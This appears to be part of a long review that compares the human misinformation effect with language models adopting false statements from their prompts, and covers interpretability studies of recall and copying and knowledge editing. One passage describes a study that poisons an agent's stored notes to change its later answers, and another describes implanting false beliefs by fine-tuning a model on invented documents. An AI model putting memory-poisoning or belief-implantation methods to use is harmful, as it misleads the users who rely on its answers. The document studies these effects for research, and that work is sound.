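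The effect persisted, which is good evidence that people were doing more than trying to please the experimenter. Its smaller size is harder to interpret, because adding options to a test shrinks part of the effect by arithmetic alone. In the earlier example of 100 witnesses, 40 remember the sign and 30 of the others follow the false statement. With two signs to choose from, guessing brings the control group to 70 correct answers and the misled group to 55, a gap of 15. With four signs, including the falsely suggested one, the scores are 55 and 47.5, so the gap halves to 7.5 even though the witnesses are no more honest. Betting also doesn't remove the effect of trust, since a participant who has decided that the other witnesses had a better view will put her points on their sign.

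In the third experiment, the researchers reversed the order, so that participants received the misleading information before the event. The two-option test showed no misinformation effect. If the later item replaces the earlier one in a single memory trace, or if the most recent memory blocks an older one, people should remember the video and answer correctly. On the activation account, the earlier statement is still somewhat active and should mislead at least some of them. Wiechert and colleagues therefore favour a single trace or blocking over activation. They do not claim to have separated the single trace from blocking, because both predict the same result in this design.

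An activation theorist could reply that the theory predicts only a small effect here. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that the strength of a memory falls with the square root of its age, that the two sessions are a day apart, and that the test comes ten minutes after the second. In the usual order, the original sign gets about 8% of the activation and the false one 92%. In the reversed order, the false sign gets only about 8%, so it would mislead few people, and a test that offers a choice between two signs could easily fail to detect the effect.

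Wiechert and colleagues urge caution for the broader reason that the reversal itself may have produced the result. A person who reads about an accident before seeing it has no scene in which to place the yield sign and may pay it little attention. Or she may watch for the sign in the video, notice that it is a stop sign and remember it unusually well. In either case the false statement would not harm her memory, for reasons unrelated to how memories are stored.

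The finding also conflicts with Lindsay and Johnson's 1989 experiment, in which people who read a false description before seeing a scene still accepted objects from the description. Ayers and Reder had used that result as a main argument for activation. But the two experiments gave people different tasks. Lindsay and Johnson's false objects were additions to a cluttered picture, and participants said yes or no to each, so they could accept a mug they had only read about without rejecting anything they had seen. In the 2026 study, the false sign contradicted the real one and participants had to choose between them, so a clear memory of the stop sign was enough to answer correctly, however familiar the yield sign felt.

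The two results can both be right if early information easily adds false details to a memory but rarely displaces something that a person sees afterwards. Cybenko's first two experiments fit this explanation, because later images interfered with earlier ones but earlier images did not interfere with later ones. But the 1989 and 2026 experiments also differ in their timing, in whether people read a description or supposed witness statements, and in how much there was to remember. To show which difference matters, a single experiment would need to vary the order with both kinds of false detail and both kinds of test.

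Loftus co-wrote both this paper, which leans towards a single trace or blocking, and the imaging study, which found two traces. Blocking is the explanation that fits both, since a person's memory of the stop sign could survive even if they cannot retrieve it. The two papers contradict each other only if the reversed-order result favours a single trace over blocking, which its authors do not claim.

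### Fifty years of experiments together

*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis so far released as a preprint, combines experiments published between 1975 and 2025 to estimate the average size of the effect. Its latest version covers 480 studies, 1,998 separate estimates and 59,079 participants. The average effect is *g* = 0.735, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.663 to 0.808. Here *g* is the difference between misled and control groups in standard deviations, the usual spread of scores within a group. This means the average misled participant does worse than about 77% of the control group.

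The effects behind that average vary widely. The meta-analysis reports an *I*² of 92.21%, which means that chance variation in who took part accounts for less than a tenth of the variation between estimates. It estimates the variance of the true effects at 0.697, so their standard deviation is about 0.83, larger than the average effect. If the true effects followed a bell curve, 95% of them would lie between about −0.9 and 2.4, and nearly one experiment in five would have a true effect below zero. A bell curve may describe these data badly, but the spread is far too wide for the average to predict what a new experiment will find. The meta-analysis suggests that "the misinformation effect" may be a name for several related phenomena.

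They found, as Blank and Launay had, that a warning after the false account reduces the effect. The effect was also larger where the control group was more accurate, as it was in the modified tests that Payne and colleagues had pooled. Luck may again explain part of this, and a more accurate control group also differs more from people who follow the false account, whether or not anyone's memory has changed. They reasonably interpret their results as a mixture of effects on memory and strategies for answering, but averaging over so many kinds of test cannot show how large each part is.

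Unlike the experiments with *24*, the meta-analysis found that a test between the event and the false account did not significantly change the size of the effect. One likely reason is that it combines early tests with opposite consequences, such as detailed questions, which tend to make people more suggestible, and free recall, which does not. Another is that it defines the effect as a loss of accuracy. Gordon and Thomas had concluded that early questions reliably increase reports of the false detail but do not reliably reduce reports of the original. Averaged over hundreds of studies, that pattern could leave accuracy much the same. The pattern would also be expected if an early test mainly helps people learn the false account, and it does not support the idea that recalling an event generally opens the original memory to being rewritten.

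## Language models that adopt a false statement from the prompt (2021 to 2026)

A language model learns that Canberra is Australia's capital from many texts during training, and may still answer "Sydney" because a document in the prompt says so. Its parametric knowledge is closer to a person's general knowledge than to a witness's memory of one burglary. Psychologists have also studied whether a false account can make people answer wrongly about things they have known for years, usually by hiding the errors in short stories.

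### False facts learned from stories

In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) ran three experiments in which people read stories containing true and false claims about the real world, then took a general-knowledge test. Readers used the stories to answer the questions, repeating false claims as well as true ones, and reading the stories more than once increased the effect. Readers were aware of using the stories, but they also became more likely to think they had known the answers before the experiment. This was true even of wrong answers that people who had not read the story rarely gave.

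Some of these readers may never have known the right answer, like the witness who never noticed the hammer. To check this, Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, asked people the general-knowledge questions two weeks before they read the stories. One story claimed that Franklin invented the light bulb. On the final test, people repeated such errors on questions they had first answered correctly, even those they had answered with the highest level of confidence. The misinformation effect was as large for facts people had known as for facts they had not.

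Ignorance can't explain that result. Deference to the experimenter explains it less well than it explains errors about a burglary, because the final test asked who invented the light bulb, not who invented it in the story. A reader who remembered Edison had little reason to think that the experimenter wanted "Franklin". Fazio and colleagues describe the errors as entering people's knowledge, but a reader may still know that it was Edison and answer "Franklin" because that name comes to mind first.

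People can also know the right answer and not consult it. The illusory truth effect is the tendency to find repeated statements more believable. According to *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, the effect occurs even for statements people know enough to reject, because they sometimes rely on how easily a statement comes to mind. The paper calls this "knowledge neglect". It differs from blocking because the person does not look for the right answer.

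Marsh and Fazio found in *Learning errors from fiction* (2006) that readers who were warned that stories contained errors relied on those errors just as much as readers who were not warned. Using easier stories, written for 12-year-olds, did not help either, though these should have left readers more attention for checking. People repeated fewer errors only when they had to press a key each time they noticed one. They still repeated about 5% of the errors they had caught, as Dreyer (2013) notes in a summary of the work.

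Recently studying the right answer does protect people. *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors* describes experiments in which people either studied the correct answers before reading the stories or had to recall them. Recalling them did not help, just as it had not helped the viewers of *24*.

Readers also forget where they learned a fact from a story. Barber, Rajaram and Marsh (2008), in *Fact learning*, asked readers whether they remembered learning an answer or just knew it. Two days later, readers were more likely to say they just knew the story's facts. A reader who remembers a claim but not the occasion when she learned it can then confuse its source.

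### Asking a model with and without the false statement

The usual experiment on a language model resembles the one by Fazio and colleagues. Researchers ask the model questions without any supporting text and keep the ones it answers correctly. They then add a false statement to the context and ask each question again. The share of these questions on which the model switches to the false answer measures how readily the statement overrides what the model learned in training.

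A language model is a better subject than Christiaansen and Ochalek's students in one respect, because it has no record of its first answer unless the experimenter includes that answer in the context.

Screening the questions doesn't remove every one that the model didn't know. If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 40, it will get about 10 of those right by luck. The experimenter then keeps about 70 questions, and the model guessed on about one in seven of them.

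In 2021 Longpre and colleagues formally defined the conflict between information in the prompt and knowledge learned in training, and tried to reduce it with further training. In 2023 Xie and colleagues developed a method for writing evidence against facts a model had learned, and found that whether the model accepted the evidence depended strongly on how coherently the prompt presented it. The same year, Yu and colleagues used a single false sentence in each prompt. For example, one prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. Models were more likely to give the true capital when the country and the false city were common in the training data.

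It isn't obvious what the model should answer because, as Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) point out in *Memory vs. Context?*, facts change after training ends. Argentina were the football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that match should follow a prompt that reports the result, even though the result contradicts its parametric knowledge. The prompt about Poland has the same form. A model that answers "London" may be showing response bias by doing what its training has rewarded, much like the witnesses who, in Blank and Launay's view, misunderstood their task.

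Most experiments on models share a weakness of the standard test. Fouilhé and colleagues, for example, checked whether a model's answer contained the true capital or the false one, then compared the probabilities the model gave to the two. McCloskey and Zaragoza's remedy of testing with a new item is easier to apply to a model than to a person, because a model gives a probability to every possible answer, so no forced choice is needed. These invented figures show how it would work for the prompt about Poland.

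| Case | Warsaw | London | Paris | Warsaw's probability divided by Paris's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false statement | 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 900 |
| "London" takes the same proportion from every other answer | 18% | 80% | 0.02% | 900 |
| "Warsaw" has also lost strength | 4% | 94% | 0.02% | 200 |

The model answers "London" in both of the lower rows. Its preference for Warsaw over Paris, which the prompt never mentioned, is unchanged in the middle row, as one would expect if the model simply favours whatever the prompt asserts. That preference is much weaker in the bottom row, which would be evidence that the false statement had impaired access to the stored capital. A test that compares only Warsaw with London shows a large effect in both rows, so it can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

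### What makes a model keep its stored answer

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated Yu's experiment on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters, from the older Pythia and GPT-2 families and the recent Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They produced 47,299 prompts by pairing 218 countries with the capitals of other countries. They also tested smaller sets of prompts about athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' headquarters and founders, and official languages.

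Each model was also tested on the facts without a false statement in the prompt. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the set. When one of these models repeats a false author, there is no stored answer for the false one to overwrite.

Capitals are different, because every model with at least 1.4 billion parameters could complete at least 85% of the sentences about them. When the prompt contained the false statement, the 31 models gave the true capital only 30% of the time on average. Even if the eight models smaller than 1.4 billion parameters had never given it, the other 23 would have averaged only about 40%, so the false statement apparently lowered their accuracy by at least 45 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the models completed a sentence in the test without the false statement and answered a question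 in the test with it.

Larger models kept the stored answer more often for all six kinds of fact. The correlation between model size and keeping the stored answer ranged from 0.43 for official languages to 0.81 for authors and founders. Some of this correlation exists because larger models have more stored answers to give, not because they are better at resisting the false statement. This is probably why the correlation was weakest for languages and capitals, which even fairly small models knew.

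How often a fact appears in ordinary text also mattered, though less consistently. In 17 of the 31 models, the true capital was clearly more likely to survive for countries that writers mention often. Loftus and colleagues had inferred from their 1978 experiments that weak memories are easier to alter. These 17 models fit that idea better than Fazio's readers do, for whom knowing a fact well gave no protection. But the effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Qwen3's developers report training it on about 120 times as much text as Pythia, and Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that it may have learned even rare capitals so thoroughly that frequency no longer matters. They acknowledge that their measure of frequency, taken from a general collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia, may not match Qwen3's training text.

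The wording of the question had the largest effect. The researchers kept the false statement fixed and changed only what followed it, for instance by replacing the question with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is". In Qwen3-14B, one such change shifted how often the model gave the true capital by 95 percentage points, so it must have done so at least 95% of the time with one wording and at most 5% with the other.

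After reading the false statement, Qwen3-14B could still produce nearly every true capital when the question was worded the right way. This is the same kind of evidence as Bekerian and Bowers's finding that people could remember the stop sign when tested in the order of the slides, but it is much cleaner because the same model can answer both versions of the question about the same country. The result is compatible with blocking, if some wordings are better cues for the stored capital, and with response bias, if some wordings suggest a question about the prompt and others a question about the world.

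When the researchers replaced the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) that elaborated on it, all 31 models followed the context more often. The median rise was 19 points, and the range was 1 to 57. One would expect this result from either trust or competition, because the longer passage gives more reasons to accept the claim but also repeats and develops it.

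Researchers also found an effect with no good human counterpart when they inserted a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia gave the false capital 29% of the time without this filler and 93% of the time with 128 tokens of it. Trust in the false statement can't explain the increase, because a paragraph about plant cells gives no reason to believe that London is in Poland. The longer prompt may look more like a reading exercise whose answer is in the passage, but the experiment doesn't test this. In other model families, the same filler often lowered the share of false answers, by up to 28 percentage points in Qwen3 models and up to 39 in Ministral-3 models. This is more like a witness whose memory of a written account fades with time.

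A list of true statements about the capitals of other countries reduced the number of false answers from the Pythia models, and longer lists reduced it more. The list may have helped the models retrieve real capitals, as studying the right answers did for readers of stories, although it did not include the country in the question. It may also have indicated that the question was about real geography.

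Post-training is further training that teaches a text-continuing model to follow instructions or reason at length. Its effect differed between model families. The table shows the share of prompts on which the 31 models gave the stored answer, and the percentage-point change in that share after post-training in two families.

| Kind of fact | Stored answer given, all 31 models | Qwen3 | Ministral-3 Instruct | Ministral-3 Reasoning |
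|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 30% | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Athlete's sport | 22% | −11.8 | +7.1 | −3.0 |
| Author of a book | 18% | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
| Company headquarters | 7% | +0.1 | +12.1 | −2.4 |
| Company founder | 7% | −11.1 | +17.1 | +2.8 |
| Official language | 58% | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |

Ministral-3's Instruct and Reasoning versions start from the same model, yet their scores differ by 55 points after a false statement about a capital. It is more plausible that the two kinds of post-training taught the model different habits about when to go along with the prompt than that one version forgot the world's capitals. This makes the gap the clearest sign of response bias in the data, but post-training can also change what a model knows, and the table alone does not separate the two effects.

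### Who supplies the false statement

In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's susceptibility to misinformation depends on who presents it. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to do what users ask, relies on a format that marks each message as coming from the user or the assistant (the model itself). The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and four open models with seven or eight billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that the earlier GPT-4 could answer easily. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly without help, then added a paragraph that argued for a wrong option.

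They presented the paragraph in the same user message as the question, in a separate user message, or in an earlier assistant message, as if the model had written it. Five of the six instruction-tuned models, all except Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adopted the false answer more often when the paragraph came in a separate user message than when it came from the assistant. All six were more easily misled when the paragraph came in a separate user message than when it was in the same message as the question. The difference was 5 to 8 points for most models and averaged 22 for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

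Han and colleagues then tested the same four open models before instruction tuning. All four were most susceptible to text attributed to the assistant. After tuning, three of them were most susceptible to text from the user.

The false paragraph and the stored fact it contradicts are the same in each arrangement. If reading the paragraph damaged or hid the fact, it isn't clear why the label on the message should matter. The label would matter a great deal if the model has learned whose statements to go along with, as a witness may defer to the experimenter's narrative. A defender of blocking could reply that a model processes text more strongly when it comes from the user, so the text competes better with the stored answer. But the advantage of the user's messages shrank as the false text got longer, and some models ended up misled more by the assistant's text. Han and colleagues found no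 explanation for this pattern, which counts against any simple rule that the user's text always misleads more.

These experiments compare claims made by a user with claims in the model's own earlier messages. They don't compare a user's claim with one on a web page that the user has asked the model to read, which may affect the model differently. Sakib and Das (2026), in *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, tested a third arrangement, in which nobody asserts the falsehood when the question is asked. They built an agent, a program in which a language model can look things up and keep notes between conversations. An earlier conversation planted false statements in the notes, and the agent then answered ordinary four-option questions on machine learning, cybersecurity and networking.

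The false notes changed 82 of 1,064 answers, or about 8%. Nearly all the changes came from the weaker models. The rates that Sakib and Das report imply that Phi3-14B, an open model, accounts for 57 changes and Gemma2-9B for at least 15, so GPT-4o mini and the newer GPT-5.4 mini together changed at most about 10 of their 532 answers.

Phi3-14B was also the least accurate of the four, which suggests that many of its changes were on questions where it had no firm answer. That can't explain all of them. It answered 104 of the 110 machine-learning questions correctly before the false notes and changed 19 answers after them, so at least 13 of the changed answers had been correct. Some answers might have changed even without the notes, since a model doesn't always give the same answer twice.

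GPT-5.4 mini answered at least 98% of these questions correctly with clean notes, and it rarely changed an answer afterwards. Answers changed far more often in the experiments with capitals, but those experiments differed in more than the model. Fouilhé and colleagues put the falsehood directly before the question, whereas the agent might not look up the false note, or might find other evidence alongside it. None of the models in these experiments was among the largest in 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to how the strongest current models behave.

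### Warnings and the source of an answer

Han and colleagues also added a simple warning about misinformation to the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini then adopted fewer false answers, but the four smaller models did not change significantly. Readers of stories also ignored a general warning, but the experiment can't establish that the smaller models resemble those readers and the larger ones resemble warned witnesses. OpenAI's models differ from the others in training as well as size, and the warning may have failed only because the smaller models were poor at applying the instruction to the paragraph that followed.

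Han and colleagues count a model as misled only if it picks the option that the false paragraph supports. A warned model that picks a different wrong option therefore counts as a success, much as a witness can pass a memory test by avoiding the falsely suggested item. Since the researchers kept only questions the model had answered correctly, the models that avoided the false option probably returned to the right answer in most cases, but reporting how often they did so would settle the question.

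Following a warning also requires less of a model than the source test that Lindsay and Johnson used. To imitate their test, an experimenter would ask the model for the capital of Australia and also ask whether its answer came from the document or from what it already knew. Han and colleagues, Fouilhé and colleagues, and Sakib and Das scored only the answers. Sakib and Das mention that the reasoning a model writes before answering might help explain why it followed a false note, but they did not use it because such reasoning can be unreliable. These results therefore don't show whether a model that answers "Sydney" could correctly attribute the answer to the document.

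For a model, the question has two parts: whether the document mentioned Sydney, and whether the model would have answered "Sydney" without the document. The first is easy in principle, because the document is still in the context and the model can find the statement there, as a witness could if she still had the narrative. The second depends on the model's parametric knowledge. Readers of stories made mistakes on this second part when they thought they had always known a fact they had just learned from the story. An experimenter can check a model's claim directly by deleting the document and asking again, which is not possible with a person who has read the story.

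*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing whether models keep what they read in a prompt separate from what they learned in training. The researchers wrote 1,200 questions about the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme. They then made ten altered versions of each text, replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, and asked the same questions about them. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The correct answer is always the one in the text, so the relevant error is the reverse of the misinformation effect, in which a fact from training displaces what the model has just read.

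All nine models did worse on the invented texts, by up to 15.7%, when the questions required reasoning and the answer depended on the replaced details. But when a model got an invented version wrong, it rarely gave the real-world answer instead. That is reassuring about models told to answer from a document, though the test made real-world answers easy to avoid, because an article about an invented space programme with invented astronauts offers few cues to the Apollo facts.

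Some of the questions could not be answered from the text, and the right response was to decline. For the real article, a model might know the missing fact from training and supply it as though the article had mentioned it, which it could not do for the invented one. Models that mix up the two sources should therefore decline more reliably when the article is invented. On the reasoning questions, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, declined more reliably for the invented article, by 4.2 points. OLMo-3-7B-Think, from the same family, declined more reliably for the real one, by 5.5 points, and GPT-OSS-20B showed no clear difference. A model can also fail to decline for reasons unrelated to its training, such as a general readiness to produce an answer, so these mixed results are weak evidence for or against source confusion.

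### Two accounts in one prompt

In the experiments on capitals and quiz questions, training corresponds to the event and the prompt to the later account. The comparison is limited because training always comes first. An experimenter can't reverse the order, as Wiechert and colleagues did with the car accident, to test whether the model favors the later item because it is later. Training also presents a fact many times in many texts, while the false statement usually appears once.

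Both accounts can instead go into one prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues, following a 2024 classification by Xu and colleagues, distinguish conflicts between two pieces of context from conflicts between the context and what the model learned in training. Conflicts within the context come up whenever a model searches for documents and finds two that disagree. They are also closer to the original misinformation experiment, because the event can be an invented burglary that no training text describes. The prompt would describe the burglary, add a second witness's statement with the false detail, and ask what the burglar took.

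Experimenters control the event, so they can use all of the earlier manipulations. Putting the second witness's statement before the description of the burglary would test whether the model favours the most recent account. Swapping the labels, so that the screwdriver comes from the description and the hammer from the witness, would test whether it favours one kind of source. The modified test would show whether the screwdriver has any effect beyond competing with the hammer as an answer.

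A wrong answer in this design would still mean something different from a wrong answer by a witness, who has to rely on her memory of the slides. The model has the sentence about the hammer in its context when it answers, so if it replies "a screwdriver", it has either given more weight to the second account or failed to use that sentence.

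## What happens to the stored fact inside a language model (2023 to 2026)

A false statement in a prompt cannot overwrite what a language model learned in training, because answering a question does not change the model's weights. If a document in the prompt leads a model to name Rome as the capital of France, the weights still store "Paris".

This settles whether a prompt overwrites the stored fact, but it doesn't explain why the model answers incorrectly. The model may retrieve "Paris" as strongly as it would without the false statement and still give "Rome" a higher score. Or the false statement may suppress the stored answer, so that the model retrieves "Paris" only weakly or not at all.

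### Outcompeted or suppressed

A model chooses its next word by giving every candidate a score, called a logit. Only the differences between scores matter. If one candidate's score is *d* points above another's, the model picks it in a choice between the two with probability *e*^*d* / (1 + *e*^*d*). A 2-point lead gives a probability of about 88%. The scores in this table are invented.

| Case | Paris | Rome | Madrid | Choice between Paris and Rome | Choice between Paris and Madrid |
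|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false text | 12 | 10 | 9 | Paris 88% | Paris 95% |
| The false text adds 4 to Rome | 12 | 14 | 9 | Rome 88% | Paris 95% |
| The false text takes 4 from Paris | 8 | 10 | 9 | Rome 88% | Paris 27% |

As with Warsaw and London, the standard test gives the same result for both false texts, and only the modified test, which here compares Paris with Madrid, distinguishes them. The score for Paris alone is not enough, because a text that lowered every city's score by 4 would not change any of the model's choices. It would also be better to use several cities in place of Madrid, since a text about Rome might raise or lower the score of one of them.

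No published study seems to have run this test in full on models that had just received a false statement. *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets models choose between the stored answer, the false one and "none", so the false answer is still available. The evidence on suppression is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from researchers who looked inside the models.

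### How a transformer recalls and copies

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token of a text as a long list of numbers and revise that list in a series of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets a token's representation take in information from earlier tokens, using separate units called heads that can pick up different kinds of information. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token by itself. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's representation into scores for possible next tokens.

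Meng and colleagues (2022) and Geva and colleagues (2023) traced how a language model recalls a fact such as the capital of France. MLPs in the early and middle layers add stored information to the representation of "France". Attention heads in later layers then extract the capital and pass it to the end of the question, where the model produces its answer.

Language models use a different mechanism to copy from the prompt than to recall a stored fact. Some attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current phrase and raise the score of the word that followed it. If the prompt contains "The capital of France is Rome", such a head raises the score of "Rome" when "The capital of France is" appears again. The answer "Paris" originates at the word "France" and the answer "Rome" at the earlier word "Rome", and both reach the end of the question.

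### Changing the balance between the two answers

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for the attention heads responsible for their results on false capitals. In Pythia-1.4b, the model they studied most closely, they calculated how much each of the 384 heads raised the score of the true capital relative to the false one. Then they multiplied the output of a single head by a chosen number and recorded how the answers changed over 62,992 prompts.

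Normally, the model gave the false capital 26% of the time and the true one 43%. Multiplying the output of one attention head in layer 15 by −0.7 raised the false capital to 86% and reduced the true one to 4%. Strengthening the same head raised the true capital only to 50%.

A negative multiplier reverses the head's effect rather than just switching it off, so a head that had favoured the true capital now makes it less likely. The experiment therefore shows that suppressing the stored answer would be enough to cause the error, but not that a false statement normally suppresses it. The head also favoured geographical words in general. When Yu and colleagues made the same adjustment for other kinds of fact, such as which company developed a product, both true and false answers became rarer.

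Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, followed the true and false answers to a prompt through the layers of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 117 million parameters. Each of their 10,000 prompts began with the word "Redefine" and a false statement, for instance that the iPhone was developed by Google, and then repeated the statement without its last word. GPT-2 scored the false answer above the true one in 96% of cases. To see how, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the intermediate layers.

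The scores of both answers rose from below 1 in the early layers to about 15 at the end, and the false answer scored higher after the fifth layer. Fouilhé and colleagues later used the same method on their 31 models and found that the gap between the scores became decisive only in the second half of the network.

If the stored answer's score keeps rising, the false statement has not completely blocked recall. The experiment can't rule out that the statement weakened recall, because it compares Apple with Google and has no unmentioned company as a reference. The prompt is also an odd test of misinformation, since "Redefine" can be read as an instruction to accept the new statement.

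Two attention heads favoured the true answer mainly by picking up the false one ("Google") from the prompt and lowering its score. Without these heads, the share of true answers fell from 4.1% to 0.7%. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the heads' attention to the false word by five, the true answer won in half of the cases. Similar changes to three heads in the larger Pythia-6.9B raised the share of true answers from 30% to 50%.

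Weakening "Google" is a little like taking the screwdriver off the list of options. In the cases that changed, "Apple" was strong enough to become the model's answer once "Google" was weaker, although nobody had done anything to help the model recall it. In the other half, "Apple" may have been weak or "Google" still too strong.

Such precise findings do not carry over well to newer models. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues reproduced the main results on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found that the heads of Llama 3.1 8B were much less specialised. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), Gaotang Li and colleagues found that a slight change in the degree of conflict can switch a head from favouring the prompt to favouring stored knowledge, and that the effects of several interventions do not simply add up. A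 "memory head" therefore favours stored answers on a particular set of prompts and may behave differently on others.

The asymmetry that Yu and colleagues found has held up better. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) also found copying easier to induce than recall. It describes work by Minder and colleagues, who trained models to follow either the prompt or their stored knowledge. They found a single direction in one layer's representations that controls which of the two the model relies on. This suggests something like deference, because the direction has the same effect whatever the fact. But shifting the representations along it might strengthen the copied answer, weaken recall or do both.

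### Evidence that a prompt can suppress recall

Several studies have found that models use their stored knowledge less when the prompt contains a passage. Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, gave Llama and Phi models factual questions together with text to answer from. At the end of the question, the models drew information from the text rather than from the subject's name. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) reports tests on more than 1,200 facts using causal tracing. In this method, researchers damage the model's representation of the subject and restore it piece by piece to see what brings the answer back. Restoring the subject's name did less to bring the answer back when a passage was present.

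Suppression would explain this result, but so would competition. If the model can copy the answer from the passage, restoring the subject adds little, even if recall works as usual.

Irrelevant passages are more informative than contradictory ones because they contain no conflicting answer to copy, as when a question about a film's director is paired with a passage about medieval poetry. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which six models disregarded the answer they had learned in more than 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant to the question. The passage may suppress recall, or the models may have a response bias toward looking for the answer in any passage they are given.

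The best evidence for suppression comes from *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026), a study of seven models that process both images and text. A prompt might state that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo and then ask where it is, either naming the tower or showing a photograph of it. As in the earlier experiments, the researchers kept only facts that the model knew. Models usually gave the stored answer more often when they saw a photograph. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the stored answer 83% of the time with a photograph and 2% with a name. The larger Gemma-3-27B showed almost no gap.

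Paraselli and colleagues considered two explanations. The MLPs may always supply less stored information for a name than for a photograph, so the false statement overrides it more easily. Or they may supply about as much for both, but a name lets the model connect the subject with the false statement early enough to suppress the MLPs' contribution. A photograph takes more layers to identify, so the MLPs have already supplied the stored information by the time the model links the photograph to the Eiffel Tower.

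To decide between these explanations, the researchers stopped the tokens of the name from attending to the false statement. This shifted the preference of three smaller models strongly towards the stored answer. The researchers then repeated the intervention but restored the MLP outputs from the ordinary run, in which the name had attended to the false statement. The shift largely disappeared, so most of the false statement's influence on the name had passed through the MLPs.

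Their measure compares the stored answer only with the false one, so by itself this result has the same weakness as the choice between Paris and Rome. The MLPs might have been adding "Tokyo" instead of leaving out "France". Another experiment makes that less likely. When they removed the MLPs' contribution at the name, the models' preference changed little. If the MLPs had been supplying "Tokyo", removing them should have moved the models back towards the stored answer. With photographs, removing them moved the models towards the false answer, which suggests the MLPs were supplying the true one in that case.

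On this evidence, the false statement can prevent much of the recall. This is closer to "knowledge neglect", in which people accept a familiar falsehood without consulting what they know, than to a witness whose memory of the screwdriver interferes with recalling the hammer. The experiments used short, plain statements and open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the internal tests used only the smallest model of each family. The result may not hold for much larger commercial systems.

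Another approach is to let a model report both answers, as Belli and colleagues did with witnesses. *DisentQA* (2022) describes models trained to give one answer from the passage and another from their stored knowledge. Despite this training, the passage still affected the second answer, which should have come from memory alone. That answer was slightly less accurate after a random passage than after an empty one. After a false passage, it was less accurate in some versions of the model and more accurate in others, possibly because the false answer hinted at the kind of answer required.

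### When training changes the weights

Training can overwrite a stored fact because it changes the model's weights. Researchers replace stored facts mainly through knowledge editing, which adjusts selected weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question, and fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on new text.

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025), Xie, Cao and colleagues tested seven editing methods on Llama 3 8B and two Qwen2.5 models. On ordinary questions, nearly all the edits seemed to have worked. But when the prompt also mentioned the old answer, the models often went back to it. After a short encyclopedia summary about the old answer, Llama 3 reverted in 73% of cases with AlphaEdit and 70% with PMET, two of the best methods.

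These figures overstate how often an edit fails, because Xie and colleagues built their test set from cases that had already met their definition of a superficial edit. They are also ambiguous evidence that the old fact survived, because the prompt contained the old answer and the model could have copied it. A further test could use a prompt that mentions a person who was never the right answer. If the model gave that name as often as it gave the old answer, the results would not be evidence that the old fact survived.

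Xie and colleagues also looked inside the edited models. When the prompt mentioned the old answer, less of the new answer built up at the subject's name in the early layers, much as the false statement reduced recall in the Eiffel Tower experiment. Attention heads in later layers then brought the old answer to the end of the question. Xie and colleagues traced this to specific components of those heads, which they think encode the old knowledge, though some of the heads may have been copying the old answer from the prompt.

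Two contradictory facts can exist side by side in the weights. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied models that had learned conflicting answers to the same question. The researchers could bring out one answer by replacing or switching off the heads that contributed most to the other. They found signs of the conflict mainly in the last layers, where the two answers had also moved apart in the experiments on false prompts.

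Editing and fine-tuning may also differ in how deeply they implant a fact. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) tested whether a model uses an implanted fact in related reasoning, maintains it when challenged and represents it internally in the same way as genuine knowledge. Prompts and targeted edits did poorly on these tests. Fine-tuning on many invented documents that treated the false fact as true often did well, but falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile and were represented differently from genuine facts.

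The fragile cases resemble that of the witness who adopts a false detail but keeps other memories that don't fit it. A model trained on a false capital of France still stores much other information about France, and much of that implies that the capital is Paris. This information could undermine the implanted fact even if training had removed the original one. Where the implanted fact passed all three tests, the original might be gone, or the model might still store it without using it.

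Training on falsehoods can also change how a model answers in general. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) studied models trained on false answers to make them forget particular facts, and found that they then made more false statements on unrelated tasks. A model that gives the wrong capital after such training may therefore have lost the true one, learned the false one while keeping the true one, or become more likely to produce plausible falsehoods in general.

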